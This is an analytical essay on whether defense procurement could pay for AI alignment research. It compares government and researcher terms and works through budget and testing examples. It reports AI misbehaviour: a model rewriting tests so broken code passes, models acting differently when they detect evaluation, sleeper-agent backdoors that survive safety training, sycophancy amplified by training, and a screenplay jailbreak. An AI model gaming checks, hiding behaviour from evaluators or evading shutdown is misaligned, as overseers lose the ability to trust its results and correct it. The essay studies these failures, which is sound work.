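# Military Demand for Reliable and Controllable AI as a Source of Funding for Alignment Research

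## What the military and alignment researchers mean by reliable and controllable AI

Alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue the objectives their developers or operators intend. Defense buyers say they want AI that behaves predictably, leaves a record they can audit, resists tampering and stays under command. Alignment researchers want many of the same properties, so armed forces could become funders of their work, alongside the AI companies, philanthropic foundations and government science agencies that already pay for it.

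Some people who work on the subject think military demand for reliable and controllable AI could fund alignment research. *Off Target* (Withers, Kim and Chiu, 2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicts that trust will replace capability as the main limit on military use of AI. Skeptics answer that a military buyer pays for a product that does a particular job, so work on the misalignment of general-purpose systems, such as frontier language models and agents built on them, would stay unfunded. Others worry that military money would distort the research. This disagreement is partly about budgets, but it also arises because officials and researchers use the same few words for different properties.

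### The researchers' terms

When someone asks an aligned coding model to repair a program, it tries to repair the program. A misaligned model pursues some other objective, for example by rewriting the tests so that the broken program appears to pass. CNAS notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, occasionally did this even when instructed not to. A model that tries to repair the program but fails for lack of skill is not misaligned.

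Specification means stating what a system should do precisely enough to train and test it. In one experiment that CNAS describes, researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects using feedback from human judges who watched through a camera. The judges had in effect specified the appearance of grasping, so the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where it looked as if it had succeeded.

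Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone attacks it. One such attack is a jailbreak, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gives the example of a user who gets bomb-making instructions out of a language model by having it pretend to write a movie screenplay. Researchers also use "robustness" alone to mean performing well in unfamiliar conditions with no attacker present.

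Interpretability methods are used to find what inside a model causes its behavior. On some of Anthropic's tests for misalignment, Sonnet 4.5's output indicated more than 80 percent of the time that the model might be facing a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic inhibited the parts of the model associated with this recognition, which researchers call evaluation awareness, the model misbehaved more often. Its good behavior had therefore depended partly on recognizing the test, which its answers alone could not have revealed.

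*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that researchers pursue under the name "alignment." "Task reliability" means that a system does what people want of it, so any shortfall in competence counts as misalignment. "Social judiciousness" means that deployed systems do not create or worsen undesirable trends in society. "Takeover avoidance" means that very capable future systems do not work toward harmful ends, including ends they hide from their overseers. These ideals can conflict. For example, a method that makes a model invent fewer falsehoods serves task reliability, but a researcher who fears takeover may object to it because it makes the model more competent without changing its objectives. A defense agency could therefore spend heavily on task reliability and fund very little work that such a researcher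 would count as alignment.

### How misalignment differs from unreliability

The Patriot air defense system's failure during the Gulf War is a well-documented case of unreliability. On February 25, 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, traced the failure to an arithmetic error.

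The battery's computer counted the time since start-up in whole tenths of a second. To predict where a Scud would appear next, it had to convert that count into a decimal number, which its 24-bit registers could not hold exactly. As a result, the computed time fell behind true time by about one microsecond for every second of operation. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so the gap had grown to about 0.34 seconds, and a Scud flies more than a mile in a second. The "range gate", the region of sky in which the radar looked for the missile, had shifted by 687 meters. A shift of about 137 meters, which took 20 hours to build up, was enough for the radar to lose the target.

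The system had the right objective but searched in the wrong place. More precise arithmetic would have fixed the fault, as would restarting the battery, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The Army had released corrected software on February 16, but it did not reach Dhahran until February 26, the day after the attack.

The usual example of misalignment comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, where a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent became good at getting there. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to go right instead of to get the coin, and its training had never separated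 the two. The researchers counted these runs, in which the agent pursued the wrong goal, separately from failures of capability, in which it died or got stuck on the way.

CNAS distinguishes unreliability from misalignment in three ways. Greater capability helps with unreliability but can make misalignment worse. Misalignment can also go unnoticed during development, because a system with the wrong objective may still behave correctly in tests. Errors from misalignment are more likely to compound, because the system keeps pursuing the wrong objective and may counteract attempts to correct it.

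The two examples best support the point about capability. More accurate arithmetic would have kept the radar on the Scud, but a faster and more agile CoinRun agent would still run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, and would get there sooner.

Faults in conventional software can also go unnoticed. The Patriot's designers expected a battery to run for only a few hours in one place, and the Army didn't notice the drift in the system's clock until Israeli crews supplied recordings from an 8-hour run. But the clock drifts by the same amount whether or not anyone is testing it, so an endurance test could reveal the problem once the Army knew what to look for. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it can tell when it is being tested, may behave differently in the test and in use, and then a longer test of the same kind doesn't help much.

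The Patriot's error also grew by the hour, though a restart reset it to zero. The compounding CNAS describes occurs in a system whose successive actions build on one another. The CoinRun agent is too simple to show this kind of compounding.

The two failures also differ in how people can find the cause. GAO's auditors analyzed the Patriot's assembly-language programs and checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations. No one can yet do the equivalent for a large neural network, whose behavior depends on as many as trillions of learned numbers. Interpretability researchers are trying to recover some of that ability.

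Retraining can fix the CoinRun agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread across only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But this fix requires knowing which variation to add, which is easy for CoinRun and much harder for a system that helps plan military operations.

### The government's terms

The main official definitions are in section 6 of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. The memorandum, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, requires those agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

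| Term | Definition in NSPM-11 | Nearest idea in alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Task reliability |
| Robustness | Ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions" | Robustness to unfamiliar conditions |
| Steerability | Ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" toward a given set of objectives | Alignment |
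| Controllability | Ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action" | Monitoring and intervention |

Reliability in this narrow sense means performing a specified task as required under specified conditions. The CoinRun agent was reliable in this sense on the levels it trained on, so it would have met a requirement that specified only those levels.

Robustness is closer to the researchers' worry because it covers conditions beyond the intended ones, such as a moved coin. After that change, the agent still performs well if the buyer measures levels finished, but its performance collapses if the buyer measures coins collected. Researchers would also expect "robustness" to cover attacks. The White House mentions attacks in its definition of "AI incident response", while the Chief Digital and AI Office's lexicon of AI terms does make repelling adversarial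 attacks part of robust AI.

Steerability is the surprising entry, because almost anyone would call a method that dependably shaped a model's internal behavior toward chosen objectives an alignment method. But the definition requires only the ability to shape a system and doesn't mention checking whether the shaping worked. CoinRun's designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin and might well have thought they had steered it properly. The definition also covers any "given" objectives, whoever gives them. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, interprets the word as steerable to the commander's intent. That fits alignment with an operator's objectives, but a researcher whose ideal is social judiciousness would want to know more about the commander's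 aims.

Controllability matches an established research topic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, has a chapter on control that begins with monitoring and intervention. The contributors also want methods that work even on models inclined to undermine control, for example by detecting that they are under evaluation. NSPM-11's definition does not address systems that resist correction, so a dashboard and an off switch would satisfy it as long as the system did not interfere with either.

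The word "alignment" does not appear in the memorandum. The Chief Digital and AI Office's lexicon defines it, for generative AI, as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". The lexicon lists the term under ethics and governance, and describes the "alignment problem" as a mismatch between a model's responses and human moral or aesthetic preferences. An officer who looked the word up would probably think alignment was about ethics and taste, and might not connect it with a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things, which is one of CNAS's examples. The lexicon's closest term for that concern is "governable", which describes systems that fulfill their intended functions and that people can deactivate when they show unintended behavior. It has no entry for misalignment or steerability. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January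 2026 accepts the risks of "imperfect alignment" as smaller than the risks of moving too slowly but, as CNAS points out, does not define the term.

There is also no entry for interpretability. The office uses "explainability", which means giving users meaningful evidence or reasons for an output in a way that reflects how the system produced it. That last condition is hard to meet, and earlier explanation methods mostly worked backward from the output. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, reports that explainability papers rose from 2 in 2025 to 11 in 2026, and that the new ones examine what happens inside the model.

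### How defense money can reach research

Funding pull is research that someone pays for because a buyer needs the result, rather than research that a donor or science agency supports for its own sake. Defense money can reach researchers through grants, development and purchase contracts, and conditions in those contracts, and different people make the decisions in each case.

Research grants come out of budget categories 6.1 to 6.3, which the Pentagon calls science and technology. Congress sets the amounts every year. For fiscal 2025, it provided $2.5 billion for basic research (6.1), $6.3 billion for applied research (6.2) and $10.1 billion for advanced technology development (6.3), according to the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025). The department's *DoD Financial Management Regulation* (2008) describes applied research as study of how to meet "a recognized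 and specific need" and advanced technology development as work on prototypes to be tried out in the field or in simulation. The money covers every technology from materials to propulsion, so AI gets only part of it. Within the limits Congress sets, program managers at bodies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) choose a problem, invite proposals and pick the winners. They can fund alignment research directly, with no product in view, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to give priority to research on its four properties.

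Development and purchase contracts involve far more money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), science and technology made up 13 percent of the Pentagon's $143.7 billion budget for research, development, test and evaluation in fiscal 2025. The largest category, at $51.8 billion, paid for upgrades to systems already in service or ready for full production. The Pentagon buys finished equipment from a separate budget. A program office writes a contract's requirements and the contractor decides how to meet them, so the contract funds research only if the contractor thinks it needs some. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The companies largely decide how much of the revenue goes to alignment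 work.

A contract can also impose conditions that cost the government little and the supplier a lot. The White House and Pentagon leaders set the policy, contracting officers turn it into clauses, and the company chooses whether to sign and how to comply. The company initially pays for any research that compliance requires. NSPM-11 uses this method, requiring agencies to ensure, by contract clause or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which the military depends, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz describe the background, a dispute in which Anthropic refused to drop contractual limits on the use of its model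 in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

That clause is about control over the supplier, so a model that no vendor can switch off complies with it even if the model pursues the wrong objective. A condition aimed at misalignment would have to require something else, such as proof of how the developer trained the model. CNAS wants federal buyers to promote techniques that would let developers give such proof without revealing trade secrets.

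Whether a contract leads to research depends heavily on testing. The military uses test and evaluation to establish, before and during use, whether a system meets its requirements. An acceptance test is one that a product must pass before the buyer pays for it or fields it. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system works as specified, from validation, which checks that the specification suits the purpose. The Patriot's designers had specified a mobile battery that would run for short periods in Europe, and it worked tolerably well for runs of that length. The Army left it running in Saudi Arabia for more than four days, so the problem was in validation as much as in the code. NSPM-11 gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Those methods affect whether contractors fund interpretability or specification research, since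 a contractor has little commercial reason to do so for a military customer unless its product would otherwise fail a test.

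## The case that defense demand will pay for alignment research

Supporters of the idea make five claims, each leading to the next:

1. AI models are becoming skilled enough for serious military work, so what limits their use is increasingly whether commanders trust them.
2. A force can't give much authority to a system whose objectives it can't verify.
3. AI companies do too little of the research that would make verification possible, because the hardest problems bring in little revenue.
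4. The military can pay for that research instead, since it has a large budget, can wait years for results and has funded dual-use technology before.
5. The results then spread to civilian systems.

CNAS makes the fullest argument for the first two claims. Much of the rest comes from AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research. In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, its chief executive, Judd Rosenblatt (2025), argued that alignment would make American AI more competitive instead of slowing it down. That December, in the Wall Street Journal article *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, Rosenblatt and AE Studio research director Cameron Berg (2025) complained that the Pentagon was buying powerful AI without investing comparably in making it steerable and secure.

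AE Studio would benefit from what it recommends. Rosenblatt writes that the company has a system for testing neglected alignment ideas and needs broader support from government and industry to scale it up. Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work, supported the CNAS paper, though CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control. None of these authors buys AI for the military, so their writing is better evidence of what a buyer should want than of what one will pay for. The closest thing to a statement from a buyer is the *2025 AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025.

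### Why trust might become the limit

CNAS argues that, until recently, models weren't good enough to analyze messy intelligence reliably, plan a whole operation or run a cyber campaign alone. Agencies therefore lost little by restricting them. A system that analyzes intelligence has access to only some of the data, one that helps with planning has no authority to carry out the plan, and one that assists with cyber operations runs in a sandbox under human oversight.

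The agency loses more from each restriction as the model improves. A model that is good at analysis is more useful with more data, one that is good at planning would be faster if it were connected to command systems, and one that is good at hacking needs the open internet. CNAS expects models to become capable enough that wider access and authority would bring a large operational advantage, if the agency were confident in their alignment. From then on, the agency would gain more from better alignment than from a more skilled model.

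The Pentagon is using AI in war without waiting for that confidence. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Palantir's Maven Smart System. This is consistent with CNAS's claim, which is about how much authority a system gets. A model inside a platform like Maven can be useful long before anyone lets it act alone. But this use also means that the military can get a lot out of AI with alignment as it stands, and the more it does so, the less urgent alignment research will look.

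Slow adoption also has causes other than distrust. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks. The Action Plan attributes slow adoption in established organizations to distrust or poor understanding of AI, but also to complex regulation and a lack of clear governance standards. A military that trusted its AI completely might still be slow to use it. CNAS's claim is a prediction about very capable agents, and it is more convincing for them than as an explanation of what delays drone adoption today.

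### Why verification needs research

The Action Plan says technologists often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behavior hard to predict, so the model is hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan concludes that the United States could use AI more fully in national security if researchers made "fundamental breakthroughs" in interpretability, control and robustness. Earlier, according to the Department of War's *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust*, Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, similarly called trustworthy AI an important goal, particularly for systems that make life-or-death recommendations. About 70 percent of DARPA's programs were using AI, machine learning or autonomy at the time.

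Ordinary testing may not be enough to establish that trust. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agents," models that behave normally until they encounter a trigger and then do harm. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behavior survived further safety training. In other work at Anthropic, researchers gave standard safety training to models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. The models then appeared aligned on prompts like those in the safety training, but stayed misaligned on other tasks.

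Sleeper agents also connect alignment to sabotage, which armed forces already worry about. An adversary could plant a trigger like this in a model, and CNAS points out that many of the same tools would help detect both compromised and misaligned models. Rosenblatt and Berg rely heavily on this argument, citing Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications and infrastructure. It is probably the easiest part of the case to make to a general, who can want protection from foreign intelligence without accepting any theory of misalignment.

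CNAS gives two further reasons why the military can't rely solely on the alignment that AI companies provide. First, war produces unfamiliar situations, partly because the enemy tries to create them, and hidden misalignment is most likely to surface in such situations. Second, companies have mostly trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while military work can require withholding information from a user who lacks clearance, deceiving an enemy or using force. The model has to do these things when authorized and not otherwise. This behavior is harder to specify than what most commercial customers need, so a defense buyer has an obvious reason to pay for work on it.

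Still, a force may be able to delegate to an AI system without verifying its objectives. Armies already delegate to people whose motives they can't inspect, relying on training, track records and the threat of punishment. A track record is weaker evidence about a model that can recognize a test, and punishment has no obvious equivalent. But there are other substitutes, some of which CNAS itself recommends. Agencies could run exercises in which a red team plays a misaligned model with access to email or code repositories and tries to get past the safeguards. They could also buy from at least two independent developers and use one company's model to check another's. If measures like these work well enough, a force could give a system considerable authority without knowing its objectives. Some of the money spent on making AI trustworthy would then go to monitoring and containment instead of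 research into what models are trying to do.

### What the research could be worth to a buyer

A lack of trust in AI could lead a military buyer to fund research, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an AI agent with wide authority over military logistics would save $100 million a year, but a serious failure would cost $5 billion. The buyer compares the savings with the expected yearly loss, which is the cost of a failure multiplied by its yearly probability.

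| Yearly chance of a serious failure | Expected loss per year | Savings minus expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $200 million | −$100 million | Leave it unused |
| 2.5% | $125 million | −$25 million | Leave it unused |
| 1% | $50 million | +$50 million | Use it |

Research that cut the chance of failure from 4 percent to 1 percent would be worth up to $50 million a year to this buyer. That is less than the $150 million drop in the expected loss from using the agent, because at 4 percent the buyer would have left the agent unused and lost nothing.

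The agent breaks even at a 2 percent chance of failure, so research that lowered the risk only to 2.5 percent would be worth nothing by itself. A long program could spend years above that threshold before it produced anything the buyer could use, which favors a patient funder. But the buyer may already be using the agent at 4 percent, perhaps out of fear that a rival will move first. In that case, lowering the risk to 2.5 percent saves the full $150 million a year, so on paper an impatient military should want alignment research more than a cautious one does.

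This argument assumes that the buyer knows the failure rate, but skeptics reply that a buyer sees only the failures it measures. A buyer who wrongly believed the risk was already 1 percent would use the agent and see no reason to pay to reduce it.

### Why the companies wouldn't pay and the military might

AI companies have a commercial reason to work on alignment, as CNAS acknowledges, because customers won't give important work to agents they can't trust. But the companies are competing for market share, and their valuations depend on visible signs that their models are better than their rivals'. A manager can't easily justify moving scarce researchers and computing power to a problem that may not matter until later. Nobody has a good measure of how much alignment work is enough, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is doing it, so companies get little reward for doing more.

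Rosenblatt and Berg go further and say that the critical security problems "lack commercial importance." They list what they think long autonomous military operations will need:

- objectives that stay stable over long periods
- reasoning that people can follow through complex chains of decisions
- shutdown procedures that a system can't get around
- resistance to manipulation by adversaries

The items on this list have some commercial importance, since a bank that ran autonomous agents would want all of them. The better argument for defense funding is that a company suffers only part of the damage when its system fails. In the example above, a supplier that earned $10 million a year from the logistics agent would have little reason to spend $50 million a year making it safer unless the buyer paid for the work or refused to buy without it.

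Rosenblatt and Berg propose three ways for the government to intervene. It would directly fund large programs of neglected alignment research, as they say it once funded cryptography and semiconductor security. It would write alignment research into major Defense Department AI contracts, requiring companies to devote computing resources to interpretability, verified shutdown, removing sleeper agents and keeping objectives stable. It would also set up special zones for AI research on federal land, with alignment requirements from the start.

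These proposals are tougher than Rosenblatt's from February. The earlier essay proposed rewarding companies for adopting the best alignment methods, through grants, computing credits or preference in contracting, without penalizing those that didn't. It also proposed putting AI agents to work on alignment research, even if only about 1 percent of their output was useful, and reserving a share of federally supported computing for "capability-friendly" alignment work. The contract mandate in the later article is the proposal most specific to defense, because it depends on the Pentagon's power as a customer. Companies seem to respond to that power. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*, reported in August that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

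The argument for direct defense funding rests as much on the funder's patience as on its money. Rosenblatt points out that important scientific ideas, such as continental drift and artificial neural networks, spent years on the fringe, and that most alignment funding goes to a few less risky research directions. DARPA has a history of funding risky research that other funders avoid. If most unusual alignment ideas fail but a few greatly reduce deceptive behavior, a funder that can tolerate many failures could still get good results.

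CNAS more modestly recommends that the National Science Foundation, DARPA and the intelligence agencies' research funder, IARPA, look for promising alignment topics that companies are neglecting. The National Science Foundation is a civilian agency, so even CNAS, whose paper makes the strongest case for military need, doesn't assume that the military will be the only funder.

Both arguments are recommendations to the government. If demand for trustworthy AI produced research funding automatically, nobody would need to recommend it, and Rosenblatt and Berg say that American defense procurement treats alignment as an afterthought. They contrast this with China, where they say policy has stressed "safe, reliable and controllable" AI since 2017, and they mention an $8.2 billion Chinese AI investment fund. But they don't say how much of that fund, if any, goes to alignment, so the fund is weak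 evidence that military competition pays for such work.

The Action Plan is the best evidence that need can turn into funding. It called for DARPA to lead a technology development program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, together with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and justified the program on national security grounds. The plan only recommends actions, as Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* pointed out at the time, but the Pentagon now has a research program on these problems, AI Forge.

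The usual evidence that results spread to civilian life is DARPA's record. In testimony to Congress, the agency's director credited its work with contributing to the internet, automated voice recognition and translation, and satellite navigation receivers small enough for consumer devices (Walker, 2018, *Statement by Dr. Steven Walker*). But he was speaking to the people who set DARPA's budget, so he had reason to list its successes. A better reason to expect spillover is that the military now uses some of the same models as everyone else. Claude is a commercial product, so if Anthropic adopted a better training method to satisfy a military customer, its civilian customers could benefit too, unless the government kept the method secret.

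Walker's examples were also all technologies that consumers wanted. People bought navigation receivers because they were useful. A safety method that makes a product slower or less capable has no such appeal, so it might stay in the military version. This is one reason supporters care so much about whether alignment reduces performance.

### Whether alignment costs performance

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the term as the extra developer time, extra computing power or lost performance involved in making an AI system aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. By that definition, the best case is a tax of zero. An earlier post from AE Studio, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, suggests the tax could be negative, meaning that alignment would make a system more capable. Companies would then adopt alignment methods to stay competitive, whatever they thought about risk.

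The main evidence is the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this technique, people pick the better of two responses from a model, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Its predictions then serve as a reward for training the first model. Researchers developed the technique for alignment, and the leading companies all adopted it because it made their products much better.

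Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how this training affected Anthropic's early models. The smaller models got worse on a wide range of tests, which the researchers called a severe alignment tax. The two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did better than before when given no worked examples and about as well as before when given some. The training also made models that had already specialized in code better at programming. These gains count against the idea that alignment training must make a model worse.

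But the same study found that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. A model trained only to predict which responses people found helpful did much worse than chance at predicting which were harmless, and vice versa. Training on both kinds of data together solved much of this problem. The result doesn't show which part of the training produced the gains. One commenter on AE Studio's post suspected that the helpfulness training did, and that telling the raters to ignore harm would not have reduced capability.

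Human feedback can also make a model less honest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it will make a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Suppose the model agrees with probability *p* before the training. If the training is light, the change in that probability is approximately

β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

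where β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. If raters tend to prefer agreement, the last term is positive and the model becomes more sycophantic. For illustration, take a model that agrees half the time, a reward gap of 0.4 and a β of 0.5. Agreement rises by 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 5 percentage points. For a model that agrees only 2 percent of the time, the rise is about 0.4 points, so a model that is already sure of its facts is much less affected. In the researchers' experiments, gaps that favored agreement were common. They also derived a penalty that would stop the training from increasing sycophancy.

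This matters for a military buyer because an analyst who mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher needs a model that will disagree. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model flattered users so much that it became unreliable. The most commercially successful alignment technique can therefore improve a product while making one kind of misalignment worse. AE Studio concedes in its post that human feedback is imperfect and probably won't scale to much more advanced systems.

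Rosenblatt's essay also cites ten recent papers as evidence. Several are about getting better answers to mathematics or planning problems, for example by training a model to critique wrong solutions or refine its own answers. These techniques are useful, but solving more mathematics problems doesn't show that a model has the right objectives. Another of the ten studies how to reduce the alignment tax of human feedback, which is evidence that the tax exists. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this work found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that averaging the model's weights from before and after training recovered most, but not quite all, of the lost performance.

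Using performance as evidence of alignment has a more general problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) combined chat models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then compared it with their scores on two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences. The correlations were 78.7 and 62.1 percent. Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another by 67.5 percent on average, so the alignment benchmarks were measuring much the same thing as the capability tests. A company could raise its alignment score just by training a bigger model. Such scores would be a poor basis for the preferential contracts that Rosenblatt proposes. A commenter on *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, another version of the essay, asked whether the government could tell alignment work from capabilities work labeled as alignment.

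More recent results on the tax are mixed. The survey of reasoning models describes an experiment in which better safety came with larger losses in general ability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data about AI behavior to a model's early training improved its alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. That seems right, since the tax depends on the method. Supporters have shown that it can be small or negative for some methods, but their case needs a broader claim about alignment as a whole.

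Rosenblatt's F-16 analogy doesn't settle the question either. A group of officers and analysts known as the Fighter Mafia wanted a light, agile fighter when military leaders preferred heavier, more heavily armed ones. The F-16 outperformed heavier aircraft in combat, and air forces around the world bought it. But its lightness directly made it more agile, and pilots could see the benefit whenever they flew it. Much of the benefit of alignment is in preventing rare disasters, which a test wouldn't show. The "clean energy" version of the essay, posted three days earlier, makes nearly the same argument with solar power in place of the F-16. It also has a footnote, missing from the military version, saying that methods like the ten examples are "highly unlikely to be sufficient" for aligning superintelligent systems.

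The claim about performance is also hard to reconcile with the claim that companies underinvest, though Rosenblatt and Berg make both in the same article. The two can both be true, but only of different research. If an alignment method makes products better, companies will pay for it themselves and the Pentagon doesn't need to. Defense money is most useful for work that companies have no commercial reason to do. The success of human feedback is weak evidence about that work, because companies adopted it for commercial reasons. The performance evidence is useful for reassuring a contracting officer who fears that any alignment requirement will leave the military with a worse model.

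## The objection that procurement pays for narrow reliability

The buyer in the logistics example knew how likely the AI agent was to fail, but a real program office knows only what its tests have shown. Skeptics expect the office to pay vendors to remove the failures that appear in those tests, while a general system's misalignment may never appear in them.

### From a mission need to a payment

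Suppose the Army wants to buy the logistics agent. The program office has to turn the need to keep units supplied into requirements it can measure. The agent might have to fill 98 percent of orders within a day, send no more than 1 shipment in 1,000 to the wrong place and keep working when communications are poor. Outside experts encourage this precision. Recommended practices for military AI from CNAS (2024) include "clear performance indicators and evaluation metrics". Misdirected shipments are easy to count, but nobody has a unit for how far an agent is pursuing some objective of its own, so officials are likely to leave that out of the requirements.

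Vendors then bid, and officials score the bids on announced criteria. One vendor might offer to meet the requirements for $10 million a year, while another asks for $14 million because it would also study whether the agent has learned an objective its designers didn't intend. If the criteria give no credit for that study, it only raises the second vendor's price, and the vendor will leave it out next time.

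The acceptance tests come next. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, describes developmental testing as a check that a system can meet its design requirements. Operational testing then assesses whether the system can do its mission. The National Academies describe the traditional process for aircraft. When an aircraft fails a developmental test, engineers have to deal with the design before testing continues. When it fails an operational test, it goes back to developmental testing, where testers recheck its specifications and whether it complies with the contract. Once it passes, the military can field it.

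Every failure in this process gives the vendor something definite to fix and a reason to fix it quickly. But the process is better at finding frequent failures. In a campaign of 300 test runs, a fault that occurs in 1 run in 30 will appear about ten times, while one that occurs in 1 run in 3,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing at all. And if the fault depends on a condition that the testers didn't think to include, like the moved coin in CoinRun, more runs won't reveal it.

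The Pentagon's testers know about this problem. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that black-box AI components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios" and recommends testing in repeated rounds and continuing to check a system's trustworthiness over time. Josh Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, March 2025) also calls for a more agile and iterative process. Wallin wants systems to be both reliable and aligned, but uses "aligned" to mean consistent with US military policy and operational needs. A tester could confirm that an agent's behavior follows policy without learning why.

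All this assumes that the military does the testing. At the launch of Wallin's report, the Pentagon's first AI chief, Jack Shanahan, warned that competition with China could cut testing short, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy has since added to the pressure to test less. According to War on the Rocks, it requires the Pentagon to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release and sets up a board that can waive testing rules not required by statute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* adds that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses. If the office skips a test, the vendor loses its reason to fix even the ordinary faults, so the objection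 may overstate how much reliability procurement pays for.

### Approving one use at a time

When a system passes, the approval covers a stated use. A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, defends this practice in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. The article proposes that the Pentagon and AI developers jointly build a testing framework that goes beyond general "alignment" and measures a model's accuracy under the conditions of a particular mission. Officials would then accredit the model for that use rather than declare it safe for all government work.

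This objection has a lot of merit. A commander choosing a model to find launchers in satellite images needs to know how often it mistakes a truck for a launcher, and a general alignment score wouldn't help. The article also recommends leaving the work to specialized agents or ordinary software functions, because they do only what someone has asked for and tested. A component that can only look up a fuel depot's stock has few ways to pursue the wrong objective.

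The article would still let a general model orchestrate the workflow by deciding which tool to call, what to ask it and what to do with the answer. A misaligned orchestrator could therefore do harm even if every tool worked perfectly. The article also argues that the highest-performing AI is the safest AI. That is true of the Patriot's clock, but a more skilled agent with the wrong objective can do more damage.

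Accrediting each use separately also leaves nobody responsible for a flaw that the uses share. Suppose five offices use the same model, and it has a hidden flaw. Removing the flaw would cost $20 million a year and gain each office $8 million a year. Together they would gain $40 million, but no single office would pay for the work because each has a budget only for its own use of the model.

### What the logistics buyer can't see

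Suppose that 3 percentage points of the 4 percent yearly chance of failure in the logistics example come from faults that tests reveal, and 1 point comes from misalignment that they don't. The agent still saves $100 million a year, and a serious failure still costs $5 billion. The vendor works on the visible faults and cuts their contribution to 0.5 percentage points.

| | Risk the buyer sees | True risk | Yearly net the buyer expects | True yearly net |
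|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any work | 3% | 4% | −$50 million | −$100 million |
| After the vendor fixes visible faults | 0.5% | 1.5% | +$75 million | +$25 million |
| After someone also removes the misalignment | 0.5% | 0.5% | +$75 million | +$75 million |

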